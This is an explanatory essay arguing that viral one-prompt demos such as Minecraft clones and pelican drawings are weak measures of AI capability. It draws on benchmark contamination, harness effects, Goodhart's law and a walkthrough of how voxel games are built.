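# Why one-prompt demos such as recreating Minecraft are poor measures of AI capability

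## The demos and the case against grading models by them

A one-prompt demo is something that an AI model makes from a single written instruction, called a prompt, and that someone posts online to show what the model can do. People often call the result "one-shot". The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text, including computer code. Some demos are drawings and some are playable games. A few are so familiar that people repeat them on each new model and treat the result as a grade.

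The release of GPT-6 Astra is a typical case. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A couple of days later, Kuber Mehta complained in an essay on his site, kuber.studio, that within an hour his entire feed had filled up with the same five things: a copy of Minecraft, the game in which players dig up and stack blocks; the model's self-portrait in MS Paint, Microsoft's basic drawing program; an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle; an SVG of a game controller; and a ball bouncing inside a rotating box under believable gravity. The SVG format stores a picture as text instructions for drawing shapes, so a model can draw by writing. Mehta calls these tests demo-benchmarks.

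Two of the five demos can be traced to their early use. Willison (2024) introduced the pelican that October in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, partly because he doubted that any such drawing existed for a model to have seen. People were using the ball test by January 2025. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, call it a "widely used community test" and cite a TechCrunch article by Kyle Wiggers, dated 24 January 2025, about people comparing models this way. The ball test is harder than it looks because the program has to find when the ball meets a moving wall and then work out its new direction, and small errors add up. Viewers can often tell at once that the code is wrong because the ball has left the box.

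Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI*, reported for the news site The Decoder on 2 August that the community had settled on rebuilding Minecraft from a single prompt as its informal test. One user, Pankaj Kumar, had posted a version made with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It had an infinite world, 15 biomes (types of terrain) and both of the game's main modes, survival and creative. By his account, the code generated all the pictures and sounds while the game ran.

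Kobsik grants that such prompts work as a rough first gauge, since anyone can rerun them and judge the result on screen. But he says they are not a benchmark in any methodical sense, for three reasons. Nobody has standardised the task, so two people who ask for "Minecraft" may be asking for different games. There is no rating scale to settle whether more biomes should outweigh better water. And nobody controls the number of attempts, so one model's first try may be compared with another's tenth.

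### Benchmarks, contamination and harnesses

A benchmark, in Kobsik's sense, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. They use the score to infer a model's capability, meaning what it can do across a range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for. People who ask a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, for example, want to learn about its capability and rarely need the drawing. Even a careful benchmark's score can mislead people about capability for two reasons, and both apply to demos.

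The first is contamination, which means that the test tasks or their solutions appear in the training data, the data the model learned from. One example is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports a score of 100%. Because older flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the old test and 5.5% on the new one. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, Sol's score fell from almost four fifths of Astra's on the old test to about a seventh on the new one.

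The other complication is the harness, the software around a model that lets it run code, look at the results, keep notes and try again. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

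A viewer can't tell from a clip of a Minecraft clone which harness was used to make it. "One prompt" describes what the person typed and gives little indication of how much work followed. Kumar's build used 25 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A finished browser game is far shorter than that, so presumably most of the tokens went into rereading and revising the code. That is a good way to write a program, but if another model made a plainer Minecraft in one short pass, a viewer comparing the two clips would attribute the whole difference to the models, even though they had worked in different ways.

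### Mehta's argument

Mehta's complaint is about preparation more than method. His essay is short and informal, and the reasoning in it comes to this:

1. The tests are public and famous, and they stay the same from one model to the next.
2. Laboratories gain from doing well on them, because a striking picture or game sells a launch.
3. Laboratories have time to prepare between releases. Mehta puts the interval at eight weeks.
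4. Therefore a good result measures preparation instead of capability.

He does not accuse anyone of cheating, and thinks a laboratory would be foolish not to prepare for tests with this much publicity value. He believes public benchmarks in general, not only demos, leak into training data and influence developers' choices. He cites Inkling Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines that scored nearly as high on a popular index as a related model more than three times its size.

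The argument's fourth line does not follow from its third. A motive and eight free weeks make preparation likely, but they do not establish that it happened. Mehta supports the step by appealing to experience: "Every launch cycle proves it again." Each launch cycle does bring better pelicans, but the pelicans would also get better if models were improving across the board and nobody had prepared for that prompt.

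Kobsik's article includes an example of improvement on a less famous subject. A user named Chris asked Opus 5 for a car on a dirt road, told it to use no textures, and compared the result with Claude 4 Opus's output from a year earlier. The older model's scene was flat blocks of colour, while the new one had mud tracks, vegetation and layered lighting. This is weak evidence, because it is one pair of images picked by the person who posted it. But it was not a prompt that many people had been running on every new model, so Mehta's explanation fits it less well.

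Mehta also conflates two objections. One is that laboratories can prepare for the tests. The other is that models can perfect them, when a benchmark ought to be "something very hard to perfect". A test that every new model passes is useless for ranking models, whether or not anyone prepared for it. A perfect score is also poor evidence of preparation. Astra, for example, scored 99.9% on a set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish. If the pelican test has become too easy, that is reason enough to stop grading models with it, but it doesn't show how they became so good at it.

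### What Mehta concedes

Mehta's essay objects to grading models by a handful of demos, but not to demos themselves. Demos are persuasive because people can see an improvement, such as a bicycle that now has pedals, without reading a research paper, and Mehta even says there is no alternative to a good one. He admits he is unsure what should replace demos as grades. He notes that some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, rotate their questions or keep some of them private. (Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, which he does not mention, goes further by not disclosing which game the puzzles come from.) He thinks the pelican demo remains more popular than such benchmarks because most people on social media want to see an improvement in seconds, which a table of scores doesn't let them do.

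There is a stronger case for demos than Mehta makes. Kobsik points out that a prompt for a snowboarding game doesn't describe how a board slides over snow, and a prompt for a field doesn't describe how wind moves through grass, so the model has to supply these details. Many of the demos in his article also had subjects that were not well-known tests. A user called Chetaslua asked for a Roman ballista and ran the same prompt through Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three produced a recognisable siege engine, but the one from Opus 5 had more working parts and a castle behind it. A laboratory could hardly have trained for that ballista in particular, so Mehta's objection barely applies to this comparison, although Kobsik's objections about scoring and attempts still do.

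### Which premises evidence can settle

The claim that the tests are public and fixed holds better for some tests than for others. Willison published the exact wording of the pelican prompt, and it had been public for more than 22 months when Astra came out. The ball test had been public for at least 19 months, so eight weeks understates the time laboratories have had with both. The Minecraft test is less fixed, because the subject stays the same but each person writes a different prompt. Laboratories still have a known target, but viewers don't get comparable results, so Mehta's complaint and Kobsik's both apply.

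Laboratories' advertising also shows that they gain from impressive demos. On its launch page, OpenAI promotes Astra's "stronger visual judgment" in websites, games and renderings, and says the model can create and share games "directly from a prompt". Kobsik notes that Anthropic claimed "much stronger visual outputs" for Opus 5. But customers want websites and games, so laboratories have a commercial reason to train for this kind of work in general. Such training would improve the Minecraft clones even if no one at the company had Minecraft in mind.

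It is harder to establish whether laboratories have prepared for particular demos, since they rarely publish their training data. Outsiders can, however, study what preparation would do, and Sun and colleagues did this for the bouncing ball. They first turned the demo into a test with right and wrong answers. The program had to report exactly where the ball would be at a given time, rather than produce an animation for people to judge by eye, and the researchers checked its answer against a physics engine called Box2D. GPT-5, the best of the four models they compared in 2025, passed about 80% of the easiest problems with several moving objects but only about 10% of those at medium difficulty, a difference that a convincing animation of one ball in one box would not have shown.

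The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 6,000 of the easiest problems for 300 steps of reinforcement learning, a method in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model had rarely solved such problems before training. Afterwards it solved 70 to 85% of new problems at the same level, 50 to 75% at the next level up, and less than 10% at the hard level. It also solved 60 to 70% of problems with combinations absent from its training, such as a box that both rotated and moved. It still solved almost none of the problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball whose starting position makes it repeat the same path forever.

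These results partly support Mehta. If a university group can prepare a model for a famous test using a small model and a few thousand problems, doing so evidently takes few resources. But his conclusion treats preparation and capability as alternatives, and the trained model had some of both. It had learned to simulate collisions well enough to handle boxes and movements it had never practised on, but it failed on a different kind of problem. The results don't show whether any commercial laboratory has trained a model for the ball test. An outsider could look for evidence by changing the motion in a way that practice on the famous version would not cover, then checking whether the program still gets it right.

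## What a test result can show when the test is known in advance

Someone who posts a Minecraft clone made from one prompt might be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the model can do this at least once. A stronger claim is that it does so reliably, so anyone who types the prompt can expect a working game. The strongest is that the model can do other things of similar difficulty, which is roughly what people mean when they call a model good. Mehta's complaint about preparation concerns the strongest claim.

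One working example proves that something is possible. If a sceptic claims that no language model can write a playable voxel game (one whose world, like Minecraft's, is a grid of blocks) from a single sentence, one such game refutes the claim. This is true even if the laboratory expected the test and prepared the model for it, or if the game took ten attempts. This is the strongest defence of demos. Benchmark scores can rise for years without showing whether a model can make a game that a child would want to play, which a demo can show in a minute.

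A successful demo proves only that the model can do the task with the harness and amount of computation used, so Kumar's Minecraft doesn't show that Opus 5 could build such a game in one short pass. A failed demo proves less than a successful one, since a model that draws a bad pelican may draw a good one on the next attempt or in a better harness.

Establishing a model's reliability requires counting attempts. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, because even a model that succeeds one time in twenty will sometimes succeed on its first try. Ten successes in ten attempts are much better evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed ten times out of ten about 6% of the time. Reliability doesn't matter to a person who just wants a game for the afternoon, since they can run the prompt until one works.

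In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the original ARC-AGI benchmark, uses a distinction from psychological testing. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Running the pelican prompt a hundred times would reliably measure how well a model draws that pelican, but it wouldn't show whether the drawing is a valid measure of any wider ability.

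Psychologists who study animals routinely deal with this problem, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) recommends their approach for AI systems. They consider a subject's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus. When it succeeds, they try to rule out ways it could have done so without the ability in question. They may also use a battery of different tests, so that their conclusion doesn't depend on a single success. A viewer of a Minecraft clip usually sees one success, without information about the model's training or its results on other tests.

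### Goodhart's law

People often explain why a famous test stops being valid by citing Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking. Around 1970 the Bank of England assigned Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. He found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, whether money was measured broadly or narrowly. The Bank used this result to argue for ending direct limits on lending, since it could apparently use interest rates to limit lending instead. Within a couple of years the relationship no longer held for broad money.

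*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of the broad measure's breakdown to the change of regime, though critics blamed loose monetary policy. Banks that were free to compete began to offer much better interest on deposits, which the broad measure counted. The relationship for the narrow measure stayed stable. Goodhart noticed something similar in other developed countries, where the measure that broke down most was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

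Goodhart made a joke of this in a footnote for a 1975 conference. He wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The more famous version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is blunter and came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

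Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that go by this one name:

- In the regressional form, picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- In the extremal form, the relationship between score and goal held over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes.
- In the causal form, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship.
- In the adversarial form, someone else with different goals breaks it.

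The adversarial form fits Mehta's complaint best. Viewers want to know which model is most capable, while laboratories want a successful launch and know which pictures viewers will look at. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of this that they call the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. Someone with an incentive to raise a score finds another cause of high scores, one that had been constant or unnoticed, and increases it. In the pelican test, that cause is practice at drawing pelicans. Presumably no model had practised in October 2024, so differences between drawings reflected something more general. Once laboratories have a reason to make their models practise, the drawings may differ because some models have practised more.

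It does not follow that a famous test becomes worthless, as the popular wording suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the simplest possible case, in which a measure *M* is the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*:

*M = G + ξ*

If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, selecting for a high *M* does little harm, and the top scorers still tend to be good. If enormous errors are common enough, and more common than enormous values of *G*, then *M* and *G* can be negatively correlated among the top scorers, meaning that higher scores go with less of what people wanted. In demos, *G* is general ability and *ξ* includes practice for the famous prompt. The best pelican probably still comes from one of the better models if every laboratory practises a little, but if one laboratory practises far more than the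 rest, the best pelican mostly shows which laboratory that was.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet's 2019 argument went further than Goodhart's law because it applies even when nobody is trying to impress an audience. He holds that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building prior knowledge into the system or by giving it training data. His extreme case is a hashtable, a lookup table that stores an answer beside each input. With enough entries, it could perform as well as anyone liked at a given task, but it would still be useless for anything its entries did not cover. Skill at a particular task therefore does not by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. ARC Prize still makes this argument on its website, where it warns that unlimited training data "masks a system's own generalization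 power".

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has already seen. Suppose two models draw equally good pelicans, one after practising on 50,000 drawings of animals on vehicles and the other after practising on none. They tie on the demo, but the second scores much higher on Chollet's measure, and we should also expect it to do better when asked for something unusual.

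Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar kind, one with broad generalisation can handle unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks, and one with extreme generalisation can handle entirely new kinds of task. He also separates situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. Discussions of whether a model has "seen" the pelican tend to miss this distinction. A laboratory could keep every drawing of a pelican on a bicycle out of the training data and still choose the rest of the data to improve the model's results on that test. The test would then be new to the model but not to its developers, which is why Chollet wants tests made of tasks that the developers don't know either.

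*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions his definition. It doubts that the broad, ordinary notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills, although it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The case against grading models by demos does not depend on his definition. It requires only that skill at a known task may come from preparation for that task and may not extend to others.

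A more practical difficulty is that nobody outside a laboratory knows how much practice its model has had, so outsiders cannot calculate the model's efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, avoids this problem by measuring efficiency inside the test. The benchmark counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game the first time it encounters it, and compares that number with people's. Reasoning between moves is not counted. This measures learning that an observer can watch, but only if the games really are unfamiliar.

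Chollet acknowledges that a score on one task is a good measure when someone wants that particular task done. A person who wants a Minecraft clone has no reason to care how the model became good at making them.

### How far a success should change a viewer's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how a task's fame affects its value as a test. Suppose a viewer thinks a new model is equally likely to be broadly able or only prepared for the famous task. A broadly able model succeeds at that task with probability 0.95, and a model that is only prepared succeeds with probability 0.90. On an unannounced variant, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.20, respectively.

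The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the ratio is near 1, the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

| Result (all numbers invented) | If broadly able | If only prepared | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is broadly able, starting from 50% |
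|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at the famous task | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fails at the famous task | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Succeeds at the unannounced variant | 0.85 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 81% |
| Fails at the unannounced variant | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 16% |

Success at the famous task raises the viewer's confidence by only about one percentage point, even though a broadly able model is more likely to succeed at it than at the variant. The increase is small because a model without broad ability would be almost as likely to succeed. Adding more famous demos helps little. If the model passed all five of the tests in Mehta's feed, with these same probabilities for each and independent results, the combined ratio would be 1.31 and the viewer would be 57% confident, compared with 81% after one success at the variant.

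Failure at the famous task is more informative than success, since it halves the odds that the model is broadly able rather than prepared. The task can also help identify a model that is neither. If such a model had a 10% chance of success, then success would favour "broadly able" over "neither" by 9.5 to 1. A famous demo can therefore still identify a weak model, which fits Kobsik's view of these prompts as a rough first gauge, but it is poor at distinguishing strong models from prepared ones.

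Almost everything in the example depends on the 0.20, which assumes that preparing for the famous task does not help much with the variant. If the laboratory had practised on a wide range of similar tasks, a model relying only on preparation might succeed at the variant with probability 0.75. The ratio would then fall to 1.13 and the viewer's confidence to 53%, making the unannounced variant nearly as uninformative as the original. A tester therefore has to know how wide a range of tasks the preparation might have covered.

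### Preparing for a prompt, a family or a skill

The narrowest way to prepare a model is to train it for the exact prompt. A developer might train a model on good drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle until it produces one on request. In the extreme case, the model memorises a drawing and reproduces it instead of working out its own. Memorisation does happen with ordinary benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 of them and found that some base models (the raw models that developers later train into assistants) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When these leaked items received no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

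Developers can screen their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-copies and close similarities of meaning. Such a screen is designed to catch copies and paraphrases, but a task of the same general kind with different details can pass through it. In most projects it should, because the purpose is to train on that kind of task. Similarly, a laboratory could delete every picture of a pelican on a bicycle from its training data and keep ten thousand pictures of other birds on other vehicles.

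Training on those other birds would prepare the model for a family of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. No two puzzles are the same, so memorising answers would not help. But the Foundation says a developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of this type, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, almost everything in the test resembles something the model has practised, even if the test puzzles are secret.

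The Foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 as evidence. The benchmark's data files represent colours as numbers, and in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This is good evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence of a programme to generate puzzles by the million, and the Foundation leaves open whether the exposure was intentional. Contest entrants have used generated puzzles openly. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC Prize contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a small model that also trained during the test, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the team generated 103,000 valid puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the broader problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting" and treat it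 as a new form of contamination.

The broadest kind of preparation is training a general skill, such as turning a described scene into shapes or writing and debugging a game. People hope a demo reveals this kind of improvement. If a model draws a better pelican because it has become better at drawing anything, the pelican is evidence of capability, even if the laboratory deliberately trained it to draw. Mehta's contrast between preparation and capability works well for the exact prompt but fails for the general skill. Preparation for a family of similar prompts falls between the two, and these are the disputed cases.

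### Whether training on a family teaches the skill

A laboratory might reply that practising on a whole family of tasks is how anyone acquires a skill. People learn to draw by drawing many different things, and they aren't cheating when they are asked to draw something familiar. The bouncing-ball experiment by Sun and colleagues gives this reply some support, since their small model handled boxes that both rotated and moved, a combination it had not been trained on.

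In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) accept much of the reply. They say that training for a type of task, unlike training on the test questions, is not malpractice, but they show that it can make comparisons between models misleading. They divided 56 base models, all from 2024 or earlier, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. With training computation held equal, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on tasks of the relevant type, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

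Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether the additional training had merely hidden a real difference. To create a lead they knew came from preparation, they trained copies of some older models on the same material and left the originals alone. This put the copies ahead by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they then trained both groups further, the gap again fell to about half a point, so the additional training could remove an advantage due to preparation.

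The researchers also found that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions. MMLU normally gives a model four possible answers to choose from. When the researchers left out the options and measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. On two other tests that did not normally list the options, the newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Their lead was then more than 11 points on each. The newer models had learned a real skill that carried over to tests on other subjects, but people were reading the scores as a measure of knowledge.

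The reply therefore holds when the claim is about the family of tasks itself. If a laboratory has trained a model on thousands of small browser games, and the model makes good browser games that were not among them, then it is good at making browser games, and a customer who wants one can rely on that. But the game is not evidence of a different ability, such as maintaining a large company's billing software, unless separate evidence connects the two.

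What a result can show also depends on how the test differs from practice. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, an improvement may come from reusing a template. If practice and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement proves nothing, because there was nothing to carry over. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems learn from experience with business tasks, therefore spreads individual rules across the practice tasks, combines them differently in the test, and specifies in advance which knowledge should transfer and what will be new. A Minecraft clone with different colours and an extra biome could come from a template. More than a template would be needed if the blocks obeyed a rule that Minecraft lacks, so that a tower leans and falls when a player digs under one side.

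A fair comparison between models also requires that they have had similar preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw an analogy with the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became normal for everyone. The researchers likewise propose giving each language model the same preparation before comparing them. Someone comparing two Minecraft clips on social media can't do this, because only the developers of Astra and Opus 5 have the access needed to retrain them on the same hundred thousand voxel games. But that person can give both models a task that neither developer is likely to have trained for.

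## What a one-prompt Minecraft clone consists of

A browser game reaches the player as source code, so anyone who opens a Minecraft clone can read what the model wrote. The prompt is usually much less detailed than the code. In *minecraft time with astra*, tegridydev (2026) quotes the exact prompt for a game made with GPT-6 Astra, which asks for a "custom modern mobile responsive Minecraft voxel game" in a single HTML file and doesn't mention digging, hills or jumping. In *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, Scott Hanselman (2026) points out that the word "Minecraft" supplies much of the specification in such a prompt, and suggests asking for the game without naming it.

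The prompt in Artificial Analysis' *Minecraft 3D*, by contrast, is several hundred words long. It specifies how to divide up the world, names algorithms to use and defines what each mouse button does. People would call either of these "one prompt", but the long one leaves the model much less to work out.

### The parts of a voxel game

The program stores its world as a grid of numbers, in which 0 usually means air and each other number means a type of block. A single grid for the whole world would be far too big, so the program divides it into chunks, which it creates as the player approaches and discards once the player moves away. *Voxel(Minecraft Like) Geometry*, a tutorial in the manual for three.js, a popular library for 3D graphics in browsers, begins with a simpler attempt that failed. It made a world 256 blocks long, wide and high, filled in the ground and gave every block its own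 cube, and it ran out of memory after about a minute.

A noise function generates the hills. It takes a position and a starting number, called a seed, and returns a height that looks random. A simple kind picks random heights at widely spaced points, smooths the slopes between them, and adds finer layers of bumps. Because the same inputs always produce the same height, the program can delete a chunk and rebuild it identically when the player comes back. A clone can therefore have an "infinite" world, like the one in Pankaj Kumar's Opus 5 build, without storing all of it.

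Students have built such worlds as coursework. *Required Features for Minecraft Only Milestone* (2025), a University of Texas at Austin assignment, awards 20 points for the noise and 20 for making neighbouring chunks meet without a seam, which the instructor calls probably the trickiest engineering in the project. Biomes are an optional extra worth five points. The 15 biomes in Kumar's clip impressed viewers, but they would notice the boundaries between chunks only if the model had got them wrong.

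Drawing the blocks efficiently is mostly a matter of leaving things out. Take a chunk of 16 × 16 × 64 blocks, the size that the developer of a three.js clone chose in *Building KingCraft 3D Game*. It holds 16,384 blocks, which have 98,304 faces between them. If the chunk is solid, flat on top and surrounded by other solid chunks, the player can see only the 16 × 16 = 256 faces on its surface. The program finds them by checking each block's six neighbours and drawing a face only where the neighbour is air. (It can ignore the underside of the world, which nobody sees.)

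Digging a block out of the middle removes one visible face and uncovers five, bringing the total to 260. If the block was at the edge of the chunk, one of those five faces belongs to the neighboring chunk, so the program has to redraw that chunk too or the player will see a hole in the world. The three.js tutorial includes this step.

Merging adjacent faces into larger rectangles, a method called greedy meshing, further reduces the number of faces to draw. 0fps' *Meshing in a Minecraft Game* (2012) explains the method and calculates the reduction for a free-standing cube of 8 × 8 × 8 blocks. The last column shows the result of the same reasoning for the larger chunk, assuming that its surface is all one type of block.

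| What the program draws | Free-standing 8 × 8 × 8 cube | 16 × 16 × 64 chunk in flat, solid ground |
|---|---|---|
| Every face of every block | 3,072 | 98,304 |
| Only faces next to air | 384 | 256 |
| Faces next to air, merged | 6 | 1 |

To let the player dig and build, the program has to find which block is under the cursor. It casts a ray, an imaginary line from the player's eye in the direction of view, and follows it from one grid cell to the next until it meets a solid block. It must also record which face the ray hit, because a new block goes on that side. The three.js tutorial finds the cell to change by moving half a block inwards from the face to remove a block, or half a block outwards to add one.

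The Texas assignment includes collision, which the tutorial leaves out because it has no player who walks around. The assignment treats the player as a cylinder with a radius of 0.4 blocks, and the program must prevent any move that would push the cylinder into a block. It has to check the neighbouring squares as well as the one under the player's feet, since the cylinder can overlap them. Once collision works, gravity and jumping are easy, and the assignment gives only five points for each. Godot Engine's *3D Voxel Demo* (2023), a free sample project for a widely used game engine, instead gives every block a solid shape that the engine's physics can detect.

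Kumar's game also generated its textures, the patterns on the blocks, while it ran. Such a program uses a formula to calculate the colour of each point on a block's face, often with another noise function, instead of loading a picture of stone. The Texas students had to write at least three such textures to earn ten points, after earning 20 for the noise function behind them, so this feature of the recent demos is less remarkable than it sounds.

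### How much was already public

People were publishing code for these games long before language models could write them. *voxels + javascript related repositories* (max-mapper, 2013) listed 26 projects on 25 January 2013 in JavaScript, the language of browser games, although some were only components. *Craft* (Fogleman, 2013), which came out that April, is a fuller example. It is a clone written in a few thousand lines of C, with noise-based terrain, more than 20 block types, plants, a day and night cycle and online multiplayer. More than 10,800 users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, have starred it, and many people have used it as the base for more complex games.

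The total number of clones is hard to determine. Ecosyste.ms' *Minecraft* (2024), an index entry updated in June 2026, counts 37,016 GitHub projects labelled "minecraft", but that includes modifications and server software for the real game. GitHub also has a separate page for clones, which includes versions for the Wii and the Nintendo DS, one in the programming language Haskell, and coursework from a Chinese university. Ecosyste.ms lists a public clone that is very close to what people now ask models for, a browser game made with three.js that has collision, random terrain, an infinite world, and blocks to place and destroy.

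Not all of this code is good. OSGameClones' *Minecraft* lists about 20 open-source clones and similar games. It marks three as unplayable and three as semi-playable, and development has halted on half of the full list. Still, a model trained on public code could have seen each part of a voxel game many times, along with complete games that combine those parts. Outsiders can't tell which of these projects a given lab used, but a Minecraft clone is clearly one of the best documented games anyone could request.

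### Reading one of the programs

Artificial Analysis publishes the complete programs that models wrote in response to its long prompt. The page appears to date from June 2025, so the programs are weak evidence about current models, but the first one shows what reading the code can reveal. It has a chunk, a greedy mesher, a ray caster and a line of collision code, all labelled correctly, and the model's closing summary lists the first three among its features. But the mesher, the ray caster and the collision code all have serious faults.

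The meshing code goes over each row of blocks twice, once for each direction a face can point. A mistake in one condition makes it find the same side both times, so the program never draws the top of the ground. The ray caster finds the right block but records the wrong face. When the player looks down and tries to place a block on the ground, the program picks a position underground that is already filled, so nothing happens. The collision code is supposed to lift the player whenever the ground is higher than their feet, but it only checks for ground that is already below them. The player therefore glides at a fixed height and passes through the hills.

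Newer models make subtler mistakes. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, published notes by a researcher who asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build simplified, text-only versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. The researcher played each for about two hours and found them mostly playable, with faults such as an enemy called Time Eater that "does not eat time". In July the researcher re-examined the *Slay the Spire* version and found moderate problems that only close inspection or an experienced player would be likely to catch. The researcher added that models often produce work that looks good at first and worse on examination, whereas first impressions of human work tend to be more informative.

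A polished menu and attractive water in a one-prompt Minecraft clone are weak evidence that the digging works, because a model can write all three in the same hour. Viewers have learned to judge software by how finished it looks, which is reasonable when a person made it, since someone who shows a clone with that much polish probably got the digging right months earlier.

### What the clones lack

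The parts described so far produce a landscape that a player can walk on and rearrange, but in the real game the blocks also affect one another. MineDojo, a research project on AI agents that play Minecraft, includes tasks taken from players' tutorial videos, such as building crop farms, making a door out of lava, and building a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld. Each task depends on rules about growth, flow or fire that a clone may not have.

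The most extreme examples use redstone, a material that carries signals and lets players build circuits. PC Gamer's *The gamers have done it again* describes a small working chatbot that a player called sammyuri built inside the game from 439 million blocks. The player trained the language model outside Minecraft but runs it using only the game's ordinary redstone. Minecraft's rules are consistent enough that a player could build a chatbot without the designers having to plan for one. A clone could include blocks labelled "redstone" that carry no signals and look just as good in a clip.

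Simple clones usually leave out much of this. The Texas assignment makes caves, crafting recipes, monsters and mining optional. The three.js tutorial treats every block as a cube, and its author notes that fences and flowers would need a different method. Fogleman's feature list has neither monsters nor crafting. Kumar's build has a survival mode, which in the real game involves gathering food and fighting monsters, but it would take hours of play to find out how many of the original's rules it follows.

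METR's researcher ran into the same limit after the simplified card games went well and the researcher asked for both games in full. The first attempts were unimpressive. *Slay the Spire* had obvious flaws in how the player progresses, and the interface of *Balatro* made it unplayable. The simplified versions had kept the core rules but included only one character or deck, and they left out unlockable content and conveniences such as saving. Those cuts had made the task much easier, and a one-line request for "Minecraft" leaves the model free to make its own cuts.

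### The work behind one prompt

METR's *Slay the Spire* run used 26.0 million tokens, close to the 25 million in Kumar's build, and cost about $20. About 25.4 million of METR's tokens were earlier text that the model reread as it worked, and only about 192,000 were new output. If Kumar's build had the same proportions, Opus 5 wrote about 180,000 tokens. This estimate is rough because the game, the model and probably the harness were different.

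Even 180,000 tokens would be a lot for one game. *The Voxel Sculptor*, a single-file voxel game described on its page as coming "from one paragraph", has 944 lines, or fewer than 20,000 tokens if each line averages 20. Kumar's game is no doubt longer, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

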